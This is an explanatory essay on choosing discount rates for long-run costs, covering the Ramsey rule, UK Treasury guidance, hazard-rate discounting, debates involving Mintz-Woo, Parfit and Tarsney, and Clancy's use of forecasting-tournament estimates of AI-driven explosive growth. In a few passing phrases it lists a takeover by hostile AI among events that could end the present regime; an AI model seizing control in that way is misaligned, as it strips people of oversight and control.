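# Choosing a discount rate for long-run costs when AI may transform the economy

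## What does it mean to discount a long-run cost?

Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than an equal one today. Governments do it when they decide whether to build a flood barrier or how to dismantle a nuclear plant, and economists do it when they estimate what today's carbon emissions will cost people in the next century. Because the reduction compounds, the choice of rate makes little difference over a few years but can determine an analysis's conclusion over a century.

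Suppose a store of nuclear waste will leak in 2100, 74 years from now, and do damage worth 100 units. If we give the damage 0.05% less weight for each year of delay, it counts as 96.4 units today. At 0.7% a year it counts as 59.5 units, and at 2% as 22.4. Someone who could prevent the leak by spending 50 units now should do so at 0.05% or 0.7% a year, but not at 2%.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, derived a range of 0.05% to 0.7% from a forecasting tournament and then adopted 2%. Unusually for discount rates, all three are based on the yearly chance that the world changes so much, especially through artificial intelligence, that nobody can predict what a policy will do.

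### Factors, rates and half-lives

The discount factor is the weight, usually between 0 and 1, that a decision-maker gives today to a cost or benefit in a future year. The discount rate is the percentage by which that weight falls each year. With a constant rate r, the factor after t years is (1 − r)^t, so at 2% the factor for the leak in 2100, 74 years away, is 0.224. Governments tend to use 1/(1 + r)^t instead, as in HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), the UK finance ministry's rules for comparing costs over time. At small rates the two formulas give nearly the same result, and for the leak the government version gives 0.231.

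A discount rate is often easier to picture as a half-life, the time it takes for the weight on a future cost to halve. At an annual rate r, the weight after t years is (1 − r)^t, which equals one half when t = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r), or roughly 69 divided by the rate in percent. At 2% a year, the half-life is about 34 years.

| Yearly rate | Half-life | Weight today of 100 units in 2100 | Weight today of 100 units in 2200 |
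|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 1,390 years | 96.4 | 91.7 |
| 0.7% | about 99 years | 59.5 | 29.5 |
| 2% | about 34 years | 22.4 | 3.0 |

The differences grow much larger over longer horizons. Lewandowsky, Freeman and Mann (2017), in *Harnessing the uncertainty monster*, repeat a calculation about Denmark, whose real estate they value at around $238 billion. Preventing the loss of all of it in 500 years would justify spending $6 today at a discount rate of 5%, and $1.6 billion at 1%.

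### The Ramsey rule

The usual way to build a discount rate goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, gives the formula in its standard form:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is the pure rate of time preference, a discount on wellbeing only because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of the economy or, in the Treasury's version, of consumption per person. Eta (η) measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a person with twice the income gets half as much wellbeing from an extra pound. In general, the value of an extra pound is proportional to income raised to the power −η. When income grows at g a year, that value therefore falls by about η times g a year, which is why the formula includes their product.

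With the Treasury's figures of 0.5% for δ, 1 for η and 2% for g, the rule gives a discount rate of 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 2.5%. In the example of the leaking waste store, growth of 2% a year makes people in 2100 about 4.3 times as rich as people now, so losing a pound hurts them a bit less than a quarter as much. Time preference of 0.5% a year takes off nearly a third of what remains, so the 100 units of damage count as about 16.

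None of these inputs is settled. Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended raising η to 1.25 and cutting expected growth to 1.5% in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that the Treasury commissioned. The two changes nearly cancel, moving the growth part of the rate from 2% to just under 1.9%. Freeman and Groom also subtract half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, because the risk of a deep slump makes saving more valuable. Their version of the rule comes to 1.875%, which they round up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, survey answers and foreign guidelines.

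Growth statistics cannot settle the dispute over δ. People are impatient about their own affairs. In one experiment that Lewandowsky and colleagues describe, the average subject offered $15 now wanted $20 to wait a month. Whether a government should act on that impatience when other people will bear the cost is a moral question, and Ramsey himself thought such discounting "ethically indefensible". One argument for doing it anyway is that voters are impatient and governments answer to voters. Tarsney replies that people often regret their own impatience, and that future generations, who have no vote, suffer the result.

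A harder argument to answer for a positive δ is that a rate near zero would require extreme saving. Investment compounds, so a society that weighs all generations equally could always do more good by consuming less and saving more. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a calculation by the economist Partha Dasgupta that, with δ at 0.1% and η at 1, each generation should save 97% of its income. Tarsney answers that morality can also require too much sacrifice for the distant poor alive today, and nobody proposes to solve that by giving people less weight the farther away they live. The reply seems right as far as it goes. If the problem is how much morality can require of anyone, a limit on sacrifice would address it more directly than a rule that makes a death in 2200 matter less than a death in 2100. Experts remain split. Drawing on a survey of 200 of them, Lewandowsky and colleagues gave a weight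 of 65% to a δ of zero and 35% to a δ of 3.15%.

### Money and wellbeing

The growth part of the Ramsey rule, ηg, applies to money and what it buys, but not to wellbeing itself. A lost pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, but a year of illness may be just as bad for both. So an analyst who measures a future cost in pounds discounts it at δ + ηg, while one who measures it in years of healthy life discounts it at δ alone.

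British practice follows this distinction. The Treasury's full rate is 3.5%, because it adds an allowance of 1% for catastrophic risk to the 2.5% worked out above. For effects on health and life HM Treasury removes the 2% that comes from growth and uses 1.5%. Held constant for 74 years, these rates give very different results: 100 units of money in 2100 would count as about 8, and 100 units of health as about 33. (The Treasury in fact lowers both rates after year 30.)

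Freeman and Groom would drop the separate health rate. They would convert health into money year by year, let its price rise as people get richer, and discount the result at the same rate as everything else. If the price of health rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3.5%, the net discount rate on health is 1.035/1.02 − 1, or about 1.5% a year, which is the same as the old health rate. The two methods give the same answer, but the analyst must use exactly one of them. Discounting health at the full money rate while holding its price fixed would give future illness too little weight.

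Clancy's 2% discount rate applies to wellbeing. In Clancy's model, a person's wellbeing in a year is 2 + ln(y_t/y_0), where y_t is income in that year and y_0 is income today. The logarithm (the case η = 1) already makes each extra pound worth less to richer people, so the discount rate has no growth part. The 2% should therefore be compared with the Treasury's 1.5% rate for health. It is rather high for a discount on wellbeing, though lower than the Treasury's 3.5% rate for money. Tom Davidson's 2022 report on the social returns to productivity, which Clancy cites, used 0.2%.

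Fast growth widens the gap between the discount rates for money and for wellbeing. If the economy grew by 30% a year and η were 1, growth alone would reduce the weight given to a cost in money by about 23% each year, but it wouldn't change the weight given to a cost in wellbeing.

### The chance that the future never arrives

Even someone who rejects time preference and measures costs in wellbeing has a reason to discount, because there may be nobody left to harm when the waste store leaks in 2100. If the leak would do 100 units of damage to people living there, and there is a 90% chance that anyone still is, the expected damage is 90 units. A planner should give up no more than 90 units of wellbeing to prevent it.

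Several well-known discount rates include an allowance of this sort. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, for the British government, set δ at 0.1%, and Lewandowsky and colleagues explain that all of it represented the risk of human extinction. According to Freeman and Groom, the Treasury's 1% for catastrophic risk covers existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They would keep the 1% but justify it instead as an adjustment for the fact that most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well.

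Such a risk can be turned into a discount using the hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is the same every year, h, the chance of getting through the first year without the event is 1 − h. Each further year multiplies that chance by 1 − h again, so after t years it is (1 − h)^t. Multiplying a future cost by this probability is equivalent to discounting it at a constant rate of h. This is an exponential discount, meaning that it removes the same proportion of the remaining weight each year. If the planner also has some time preference, the two rates approximately add when both are small.

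The result depends on the hazard staying constant. If it were 2% a year until 2050 and zero afterwards, the weight would fall to about 62% by 2050 and stay there. Damage in 2500 would then count as much as damage in 2100.

We can also check a discount rate by reading it as a yearly chance of catastrophe. Stern's 0.1% implies a 93% chance that humanity survives to 2100, while the Treasury's 1% implies a 48% chance. Few officials can believe that the country is more likely than not to be destroyed within 74 years, so the 1% must include something besides the risk of catastrophe, as Freeman and Groom suspected.

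Clancy widens the event from extinction to any break after which past trends no longer help predict a policy's effects, and calls the period before the break an "epistemic regime". If the probability of staying in that regime is a constant p each year, the year t years from now gets the weight p^t, and the discount rate is 1 − p. Nuclear war or a takeover by hostile AI would end the regime. An unprecedented economic boom would also end it, but the people threatened by the waste store might then be alive and very rich.

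### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) places the start of the transformative stage at the point when human thinking is no longer essential to production. Until then, AI remains a tool, and scarce human thinking limits output. Growth then probably speeds up until physical capital becomes the new bottleneck.

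Explosive growth is growth of world output far above anything on record. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define it as world output in a year exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes growth that only recovers what was lost in a disaster. At 30% a year, the economy doubles in under three years, compared with 23 years at 3%, which is about the fastest world output has grown over long periods. Other definitions use a threshold of 15% in a single year, or 30% a year for a decade, so a forecast of "explosive growth" is hard to interpret unless it gives the threshold.

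The argument that AI could cause explosive growth starts from the fact that an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. If AI could do people's work, the economy could also use its output to buy AI workers, who would produce more output, and some of them would do research that makes the others more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu show that even without the research, growth passes 30% a year in a simple model if an AI equal to one worker costs around $15,000 and the economy saves a fifth of its income. The $15,000 figure depends on a guess about how much computation a human brain performs. With a guess ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 hardware prices, though those prices tend to fall. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

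Doubters of explosive growth point to the tasks that machines do not take over. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model such "weak links": even with unlimited output of most tasks, total output is still limited by the scarcest one. In their preliminary simulations, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The difference between these results shows how much growth depends on how quickly the last human tasks disappear.

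Most economists seem to side with the doubters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, included 69 leading economists. They considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even then, the median economist expected American growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, with a range of 1% to 7%. The economists cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, ageing populations, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The machines in that scenario are close to those Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind, so the disagreement is mostly about what an economy could do with them.

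## Should uncertainty about the future go into the discount rate at all?

If economists cannot agree on whether AI will cause explosive growth, a planner weighing a cost in 2100 has to allow for both possibilities. One way is to list the possible futures, estimate what a policy would do in each, and weight each result by its probability. The other is to estimate the policy's effects in a world that goes on much like ours, then give later effects less weight because the world may no longer resemble ours by then. Philosophers have debated the second method mostly when discussing climate policy, where the effects are slow enough for the choice of method to matter.

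### The case for discounting

Minz Woo (2013), in *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, defended the second method with an argument about responsibility. An employee who calls in sick is responsible for a colleague's extra work, which was easy to foresee. But suppose the boss urgently needed a report from the employee, had to stay late, missed a date and quarrelled with her partner. The employee knew nothing about the deadline or the date, and hardly seems responsible for the quarrel. Minz Woo infers that the less likely people think an effect is, the less responsible they are for it, and that in deciding what to do, they can reasonably consider only the effects for which they are responsible.

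The next step in the argument concerns what Minz Woo calls "radical societal reconstruction", meaning changes after which today's climate policies would make no difference. Humanity might be extinct, living on other planets, or running as software with little need for a stable climate. Such a change is more likely to have happened by 2200 than by 2100. On this argument, we are therefore less sure of a policy's later effects, less responsible for them, and justified in giving them less weight.

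The premise about responsibility is the weak one. An engineer who sees a 1% chance that a dam will burst and drown 1,000 people should count it as ten expected deaths rather than dismiss it as too unlikely to be anyone's responsibility. This is an ordinary expected value calculation and doesn't depend on a theory of blame.

Six years later, the same philosopher, now spelling his name differently, gave the argument that firmer basis. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo 2019) allows a planner to discount for an event on two conditions. The event must be exogenous, meaning that its probability doesn't depend on anything in the planner's model, including the choice of policy. And once the event has happened, the rest of the future must be equally good or bad whichever policy the planner chose. In a model of climate policy, extinction by an asteroid meets both conditions. Emission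 limits don't change the probability of an impact, and afterwards nobody is left to benefit from a cooler planet. A plague with no link to the climate fails the second condition, because the number of deaths depends on the size of the population, which climate policy may have changed.

Events that meet both conditions add the same amount to the expected value of every policy, so they cancel out when the planner compares policies. The planner then compares only the difference the policies make if no such event has happened, multiplied by the chance that none has, which is the discount factor. The planner doesn't have to decide how bad extinction would be, which helps because extinction has a value of zero under some theories and can't be compared with anything else under others.

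### Mintz-Woo's sample rate

For climate policy, Mintz-Woo estimated a rate by adding up three kinds of event.

| Event | Chance by 2100 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from causes other than climate | about 10% | 0.1% |
| Humanity leaves Earth | about 1% | 0.01% |
| People stay on Earth but climate policy no longer affects them | about 1% | 0.01% |
| Total | | 0.12% |

The extinction figure is Stern's. Mintz-Woo set the chance of leaving Earth at a tenth of the chance of extinction, after finding one astronomer who expected colonies within three decades and a historian of science who thought the obstacles might be insurmountable. The last kind of event includes people living under domes, which he thought at least as likely as settling other planets because the engineering is easier.

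It also includes people uploading their minds to computers with the help of advanced AI, a possibility he gave almost no weight. He knew of surveys with even odds of human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050, but he set them aside because forecasters, expert or not, have tended to predict that it will arrive 15 to 25 years after they are asked.

Discounted at 0.12% a year, 100 units of damage in 2100 count as about 91 today. Mintz-Woo called the inputs tentative. For one of them, the extinction rate, he mistakenly equates the top of his range, 0.42% a year, with a 50% chance of extinction by 2100. Over the 81 years from 2019, that rate gives only about a 29% chance. A 50% chance would require about 0.85% a year, twice his upper limit.

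The small allowance for AI now looks like the most doubtful figure in the table. Mintz-Woo himself noted that rapid technological progress could make one of the smaller terms much larger than the risk of extinction. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. If they are right, and if such growth would wipe out a policy's effects, AI would account for most of the rate.

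### The objection from Parfit and Broome

Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, thought that people who discount for uncertainty confuse two questions. Is a prediction about the distant future less likely to be correct? Often it is. If the prediction is correct, does the event matter less because it is distant? Parfit's answer is no, and his example is deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5%, he says, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The true figure is several hundred million, which is hardly more comforting.)

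If people find a remedy for radiation within four centuries, a leak then would kill far fewer of them. Parfit accepts this possibility as a reason for less concern, but the planner should then discount for the probability of the deaths, not for the number of years.

Parfit objects that a discount for time misstates our moral view, because it implies that deaths in the distant future matter less when we believe only that they are less likely. Mintz-Woo replies with the example of a coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails. The bet is worth £5 before the toss, though nobody thinks it will pay £5. Similarly, we can give a death in 2200 a low weight today and still think that, if it happens, it will matter as much as any other. The reply works as long as analysts explain where their rate comes from.

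Parfit's more serious objection is harder to answer. Predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year, and some become more reliable the further ahead they look. Tarsney gives the example of greenhouse gas emissions. Even drastic cuts would probably do little within 50 years, while fairly modest cuts would probably prevent substantial harm 150 years from now.

Suppose a cut in emissions has a 10% chance of preventing 100 units of damage in 50 years, and a 90% chance of preventing another 100 units in 150 years. The expected benefits are 10 and 90 units. Discounting both at Mintz-Woo's annual rate of 0.12%, which accounts for the chance that climate policy has ceased to matter by then, leaves 9.4 and 75, so the later benefit is worth eight times as much. A planner who used 5% because "the distant future is uncertain" would get 0.8 and 0.05, and would prefer the earlier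 benefit even though it has only a 10% chance of occurring.

This example counts against the 2013 argument, in which Minz Woo generalized from a few specific upheavals to the claim that we know less about later effects. The 2019 version avoids this objection because it keeps uncertainty about the climate itself in the model.

In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, John Broome sets out the rival method, which requires valuing each possible result of a decision first, then combining the values in a way that properly accounts for the uncertainty. He allows that shortcuts are often possible, and that in "some special cases" a planner can treat uncertainty as a discount for time.

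Minz Woo thinks no one could carry out the full method, because it requires listing every strange future and doing a separate calculation for each date. Moving to Mars in 2100, for example, would have different consequences from moving there in 2125. That is true, but whoever sets the discount rate has to estimate many of the same probabilities. Minz Woo considers this objection and suggests estimating the chance of upheaval at several dates within the next century, then fitting a curve through the points. The planner would still have to do most of the forecasting, and would mainly avoid having to value the strange futures.

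Mintz-Woo reports another of Broome's objections, using an example about war. People living before Julius Caesar who discounted by date would have judged the World Wars less bad than Caesar's wars. We find that judgment absurd, and they could have known that we would. Mintz-Woo replies that they would have discounted out of ignorance, whereas we are certain that the World Wars happened. This reply seems right for a discount that reflects only risk. If people before Caesar had been certain about the World Wars, they would have had no reason to discount them and would have agreed with us.

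### Tarsney on climate damage over centuries

Tarsney argues that discount rates are a poor way to measure very long-run climate costs, and much of his case concerns the growth term, ηg. That term gives the right answer only under many conditions, including steady growth at the same rate everywhere, equal consumption for everyone alive at a given time, stable relative prices, and policies that change the economy only slightly. None of these conditions has come close to holding for long anywhere. The resulting errors may be harmless over a few years but tend to grow with the horizon.

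One of his examples shows how a discount rate can add no information. Suppose we could give a unit of consumption to someone living 50 years from now or to someone living 100 years from now, both half as rich as we are. With η at 1, the unit is worth twice as much to either of them as to us. To express this as a discount rate, we would need −1.4% a year for the first person and −0.7% for the second. Applying those rates only returns the factor of two we started with, which depends on how poor the recipients are and not on when they live.

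Other climate costs do not shrink as people get richer. Nobody can make more tropical islands or wild tigers to meet rising demand. Over the past century, rich countries went from spending almost nothing on protecting wilderness and species to spending billions of dollars a year.

These points are strong reasons not to discount such costs at a rate meant for money. They are weaker reasons to reject a rate like Clancy's, which has no growth term. With such a rate, Tarsney has "no great quarrel" with treating catastrophic risk as a discount if the risk is truly exogenous and roughly constant over time, but he thinks few risks qualify. For example, our ability to deflect an asteroid depends on technology and wealth, which policy affects. Nobody can control nearby supernovae, but they are so rare that they would justify almost no discount.

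Tarsney's test is too strict for small decisions. A government choosing between two waste storage sites won't noticeably change the world's defences against asteroids, so it can treat that risk as fixed. His doubt is well founded for larger decisions, such as a global climate treaty or a national AI programme.

### When the two methods agree

The methods agree exactly when a single hazard would wipe out all of a policy's effects alike and the policy does not change that hazard. Take two policies, A and B, and one future year. Let S be the chance that no upheaval has happened by then. If none has, wellbeing that year is a under policy A and b under policy B. If one has, wellbeing is u under either policy. Listing the possibilities gives an expected value of Sa + (1 − S)u for A and Sb + (1 − S)u for B. The difference between them is

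S(a − b),

which is also what we get by discounting the difference between the policies by the factor S. With a constant hazard, this is an ordinary exponential discount at the hazard rate. If the hazard varies from year to year, the methods still agree, but the planner needs a separate factor for each year.

Now suppose policy A changes the chance of avoiding an upheaval from S to S′. The difference between the policies becomes

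S(a − b) + (S′ − S)(a − u).

The added term is the change in the chance of avoiding the upheaval, multiplied by how much better life is without it. Discounting leaves this term out, and to calculate it the planner must put a value on u. If the upheaval is extinction, the planner must answer the awkward question of how to value extinction, which Mintz-Woo's method avoided. For a policy meant to slow the development of dangerous AI, the added term may be most of the benefit.

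*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines which risks of death belong in the hazard. It assumes that each person has a constant yearly chance m of dying individually and that humanity has a constant yearly chance M of extinction. A purely selfish person doesn't care which kind of death comes first, so their yearly discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m). Someone who cares equally about all future members of their family multiplies that by 1 + b, where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and the discount factor is 1 − M. Only the extinction risk remains, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for the death of everyone.

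If the extinction risk M is 0.1% a year and individual mortality m is 1.25%, which implies an average life of about 80 years, the selfish person discounts at about 1.35% a year and the family at 0.1%. By this reasoning, the Treasury should not include individual mortality in the rate for public projects that serve successive generations. This result depends on a stable population. If the population grew by 0.5% a year and the planner added up everyone's wellbeing, growth would outweigh the 0.1% extinction risk and the total would be infinite. A planner who cared about average wellbeing would avoid that problem and still discount at 0.1%.

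In Growiec and Prettner's model, people who come to believe that extinction is more likely discount the future more and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. They suggest this as one explanation for the world's neglect of catastrophic risks, but offer no evidence that people behave this way. They also make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk of extinction, which is a very large exception because any measure to prevent extinction is meant to lower that risk.

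The paradox holds for cuts in extinction risk of a fixed size, but disappears if the possible cuts grow in proportion to the risk. Suppose each year of human survival is worth 1 unit and the yearly risk of extinction is constant at h. The expected value of the future is then 1/h, or 1,000 units at a risk of 0.1% and 50 units at 2%. Cutting one year's risk by 0.05 percentage points is worth 0.5 units at the lower risk but only 0.025 at the higher. Eliminating the risk for one year, which is a cut twenty times as large at the higher risk, is worth h × 1/h, or 1 unit in both cases.

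### An income gain and a permanent loss

Clancy's definition of upheaval includes economic booms as well as extinction, and the methods are more likely to give different results for booms. Suppose the chance of an upheaval is 2% a year, made up of 0.1% for human extinction and 1.9% for an AI-driven boom.

The first example is a research programme whose discoveries slowly raise incomes. It adds 1 unit of wellbeing in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on up to 100 in the hundredth, for a total of 5,050. Discounted at 2% a year, the total is about 1,475. A planner could instead list every year in which the upheaval might come and count the gains made before it. If it came in year 30, the programme would have produced 435 units. The average of these totals, weighted by their probabilities, is also about 1,475.

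The agreement depends on the boom ending the programme's gain. That would happen if AI soon made the same discoveries anyway, because the programme would have provided only a head start. Greater wealth alone would not end the gain, because in Clancy's logarithmic formula an extra 1% of income adds as much wellbeing for a very rich person as for a poor one. If the programme still left people 1% richer after the boom than they would otherwise have been, its benefits would continue at full value.

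A dam might destroy the last habitat of some animal, so that people would lose 1 unit of wellbeing every year from then on. (Like Mintz-Woo's sample calculation, this counts only human wellbeing.) Discounted at 2% a year, these losses add up to about 50 units. But only human extinction would end them. A boom would not, because people would still be without the animal. A planner who listed the possibilities would therefore apply only the 0.1% a year risk of extinction and get about 1,000 units, twenty times as much.

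That figure could be too high or too low. If AI helped biologists bring the animal back soon after the boom, the loss would end then and 50 would be about right. If richer people cared more about lost species, as the growth in conservation spending suggests, even 1,000 would be too low.

Mintz-Woo says that the events a planner may discount for depend on the policies being compared. They can also differ between effects of the same policy. If the dam also produced an income gain that the boom would wipe out, the planner should discount that gain at 2% a year and the loss of the animal at 0.1%.

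## How is a forecast of extreme growth turned into a yearly rate?

A planner who wants to discount the dam's income gain for the chance of an AI-driven boom needs to know how likely that boom is in any one year. But researchers usually ask people how likely something is by a distant date such as 2100, so the answers have to be converted into a yearly rate. Clancy does this in an appendix to his report on science, using forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The conversion takes one line of algebra, but the result only works as a discount rate under the assumptions of his model.

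### The two-regime model

Clancy asks whether the world would be better off if science stopped for a year. A pause would make people slightly poorer, since in the model a year of science raises all later incomes by about 0.25%, and they would miss some gains in health. It would also delay the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. To weigh these effects, he adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in every future year, with the pause and without it.

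That sum needs figures for income and population centuries ahead, which Clancy gets by extending past trends. Because the trends may not last, he assumes that the present epistemic regime has a constant probability p of lasting through each year. In his account, the regime could end through a war, an AI takeover, a boom, a climate tipping point or, more vaguely, because the effects of policies become too hard to forecast.

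The total value of the future is then

V = Σ [ p^t · n(t) · u(t) + (1 − p^t) · n̂(t) · û(t) ]

where the sum runs over every year t from today onwards. If the present regime still lasts in year t, which has a chance of p^t, then n(t) people are alive and each has wellbeing u(t). The symbols with hats, n̂ and û, are the population and wellbeing we should expect if the regime has ended.

Nobody has a good estimate for the terms with hats. They would have to average a future with no people in it and a future of enormous wealth, along with everything in between. Clancy gets around the problem by assuming, in effect, that a pause in science meets Mintz-Woo's two conditions: it doesn't change p, and it doesn't change how many people live or how well they live once the regime has ended. Label the world with science 1 and the world with the pause 2. The terms with hats are the same in both, so they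 cancel when we subtract, which leaves the earlier formula S(a − b), with S equal to p^t, added up over all years:

V₁ − V₂ = Σ p^t · (n₁u₁ − n₂u₂)

Suppose that p, the chance that the present regime survives each year, is 0.99. The regime then has a 60.5% chance of lasting 50 years. If it does last, people in year 50 will have 100 units of wellbeing with science and 99 with the pause. If it doesn't, they will have X units either way. The expected total is 60.5 + 0.395X with science and 59.9 + 0.395X with the pause. It is about 0.6 units higher with science for any value of X, including zero if everyone is dead and a million if everyone is rich.

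Unless humanity eventually dies out after leaving the regime, the terms with hats go on forever without shrinking, so V₁ and V₂ are both infinite and their difference is undefined. We therefore have to subtract year by year and then add up the differences, which shrink over time because p^t does.

The assumption that science policy does not affect p is fairly reasonable for AI because, as Clancy notes, the big AI laboratories work largely outside the academic system that such policy affects. It is much less reasonable for engineered pandemics, because the worry about faster science is that it might hasten them. Clancy therefore counts deaths from such pandemics inside the present regime, as a fall in n, and drops the assumption in a later part of his report that deals with extinction.

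### Is p a discount rate?

Clancy's original uses p inconsistently. He describes the result as equivalent to "applying a discount rate p", and one of his headings calls p the annual probability of leaving the regime. In his equations, however, p is the probability of staying, which makes it a yearly discount factor. The discount rate is 1 − p, so if p is 0.98, the rate is 2%. A reader who took 0.98 as the rate would count 100 units of damage next year as 2 instead of 98.

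A small change in p makes a large difference to the sum. With a stable population and no engineered pandemics, the sum includes p/(1 − p) further years of life in the present regime for each person alive today. This is 49 years if p is 0.98, about 142 if it is 0.993, and 1,999 if it is 0.9995. If the population keeps growing, the sum is finite only if the weight on each future person falls faster than the number of people rises. At a discount rate of 0.05%, permanent population growth of 0.1% a year would make the sum infinite.

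### The conversion formula

Let P be the probability that the regime ends within T years, and h the yearly hazard rate, which in the model is 1 − p. The regime survives all T years with probability (1 − h)^T, and this must equal 1 − P. Solving for h gives

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

With a 25% chance by 2100 and 77 years to go, h is 1 − 0.75^(1/77), or about 0.37% a year.

Dividing 25% by 77 would give only 0.32%. A constant hazard applies only if the event hasn't happened yet, which becomes less likely each year, so the yearly chance has to be a little higher to reach 25% in total. Simple division treats the event as equally likely to happen for the first time in 2099 as in 2024. The gap between the two methods is trivial for small probabilities and large for big ones. A forecast of 90% by 2100 converts to 2.9% a year, while division would give 1.2%.

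The formula breaks down when the forecast probability is 100%, because no constant yearly rate below 100% can make an event certain by a fixed date. A forecaster who was certain of explosive growth by 2100, but had no idea when, would get a yearly rate of 100% and would have to ignore everything after this year.

The deadline matters as much as the probability. Counting from 2023, a 25% chance by 2100 converts to 0.37% a year, while a 25% chance by 2050 would convert to 1.06%. The starting date matters much less. Clancy counts 77 years from 2023 to 2100, and using 78 would still give 0.37%.

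The discount factor at the deadline is 1 − P, however the yearly chance varies before then. A forecast for 2100 therefore sets the weight of costs in 2100 but not in other years. The formula fills in those years by assuming that the yearly chance is constant. Clancy says this probably isn't what the forecasters had in mind, but he thinks it is good enough for his purpose.

### Who made the forecasts

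The numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the organisers, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers recruited the superforecasters with the help of Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, and found the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

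Clancy describes how participants answered 59 questions in four stages. They first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed and revised their answers in groups with other superforecasters, and experts did the same with other experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of argument and revision. Finally, the teams saw each other's forecasts and reasoning and could revise their own once more. A typical participant spent dozens of hours on the process.

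*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that four months of discussion left each side's views roughly unchanged. The tournament therefore gives two very different answers about growth, so Clancy works out separate rates for superforecasters and experts.

### Paying for answers about 2100

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for being right, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 soon enough to pay the forecasters for it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives such slow feedback as one reason why ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks.

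The XPT offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and it also rewarded persuasive written arguments. For long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, in which people predict other forecasters' answers and earn more the closer they come. The hope is that the best way to guess the answers of careful, well-informed people is to think carefully about the question yourself.

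*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for this. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods. Those scored on predicting other people's forecasts were as accurate as those scored on actual outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. But the researchers could measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they later learned, so the experiment can't show that the method works over 77 years. Reciprocal scoring also has an obvious weakness for a question like explosive growth, because someone who privately expects it but thinks most colleagues don't earns money by predicting the colleagues' doubt.

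### The growth question

The yearly rates are based on a forecasting question, quoted by Hadshar in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, about whether inflation-adjusted world output in some year up to 2100 would exceed 115% of the highest output in any earlier full year. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth also compares output with an earlier peak, but the growth threshold in this question is half as high, and one such year is enough even if growth then falls back.

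The median superforecaster gave this a 2.75% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 25%. The median across all experts was 19%. Both expert medians come from few people. Among participants who also completed a follow-up survey, 34 superforecasters had answered the growth question during the tournament, compared with 10 experts, 5 of whom were AI experts.

The survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, asked many more people the same question. They answered individually and were not paid for accuracy. Applying the conversion formula to both sets of medians gives the following rates for growth alone.

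| Group | Tournament forecast | Yearly rate | Survey forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% | 0.04% | 3% (78 people) | 0.04% |
| AI experts | 25% | 0.37% | 5% (23 people) | 0.07% |
| All experts | 19% | 0.27% | 10% (58 people) | 0.14% |

The superforecasters' answer barely changed, but the AI experts' answer fell to a fifth of its earlier value, even though ChatGPT's release during the survey might have been expected to raise it. It is hard to say which forecasts deserve more trust, because the tournament forecasts followed months of argument among a handful of people, while the survey included more people but involved less thought. Clancy uses the tournament figures, 2.75% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts.

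### Adding extinction

Clancy first needed these probabilities to correct the tournament's pandemic forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a pandemic will strike this year if the world stays as it is, but thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will transform the world first and make pandemics impossible. That person would report only a 10% chance of a pandemic. Dividing this by the 10% chance that the world stays as it is recovers the forecaster's 100% belief about a world like ours. The correction raises the experts' estimated chance that an engineered pandemic will kill over 1% of humanity by 2100 from 10.25% to 14.62%.

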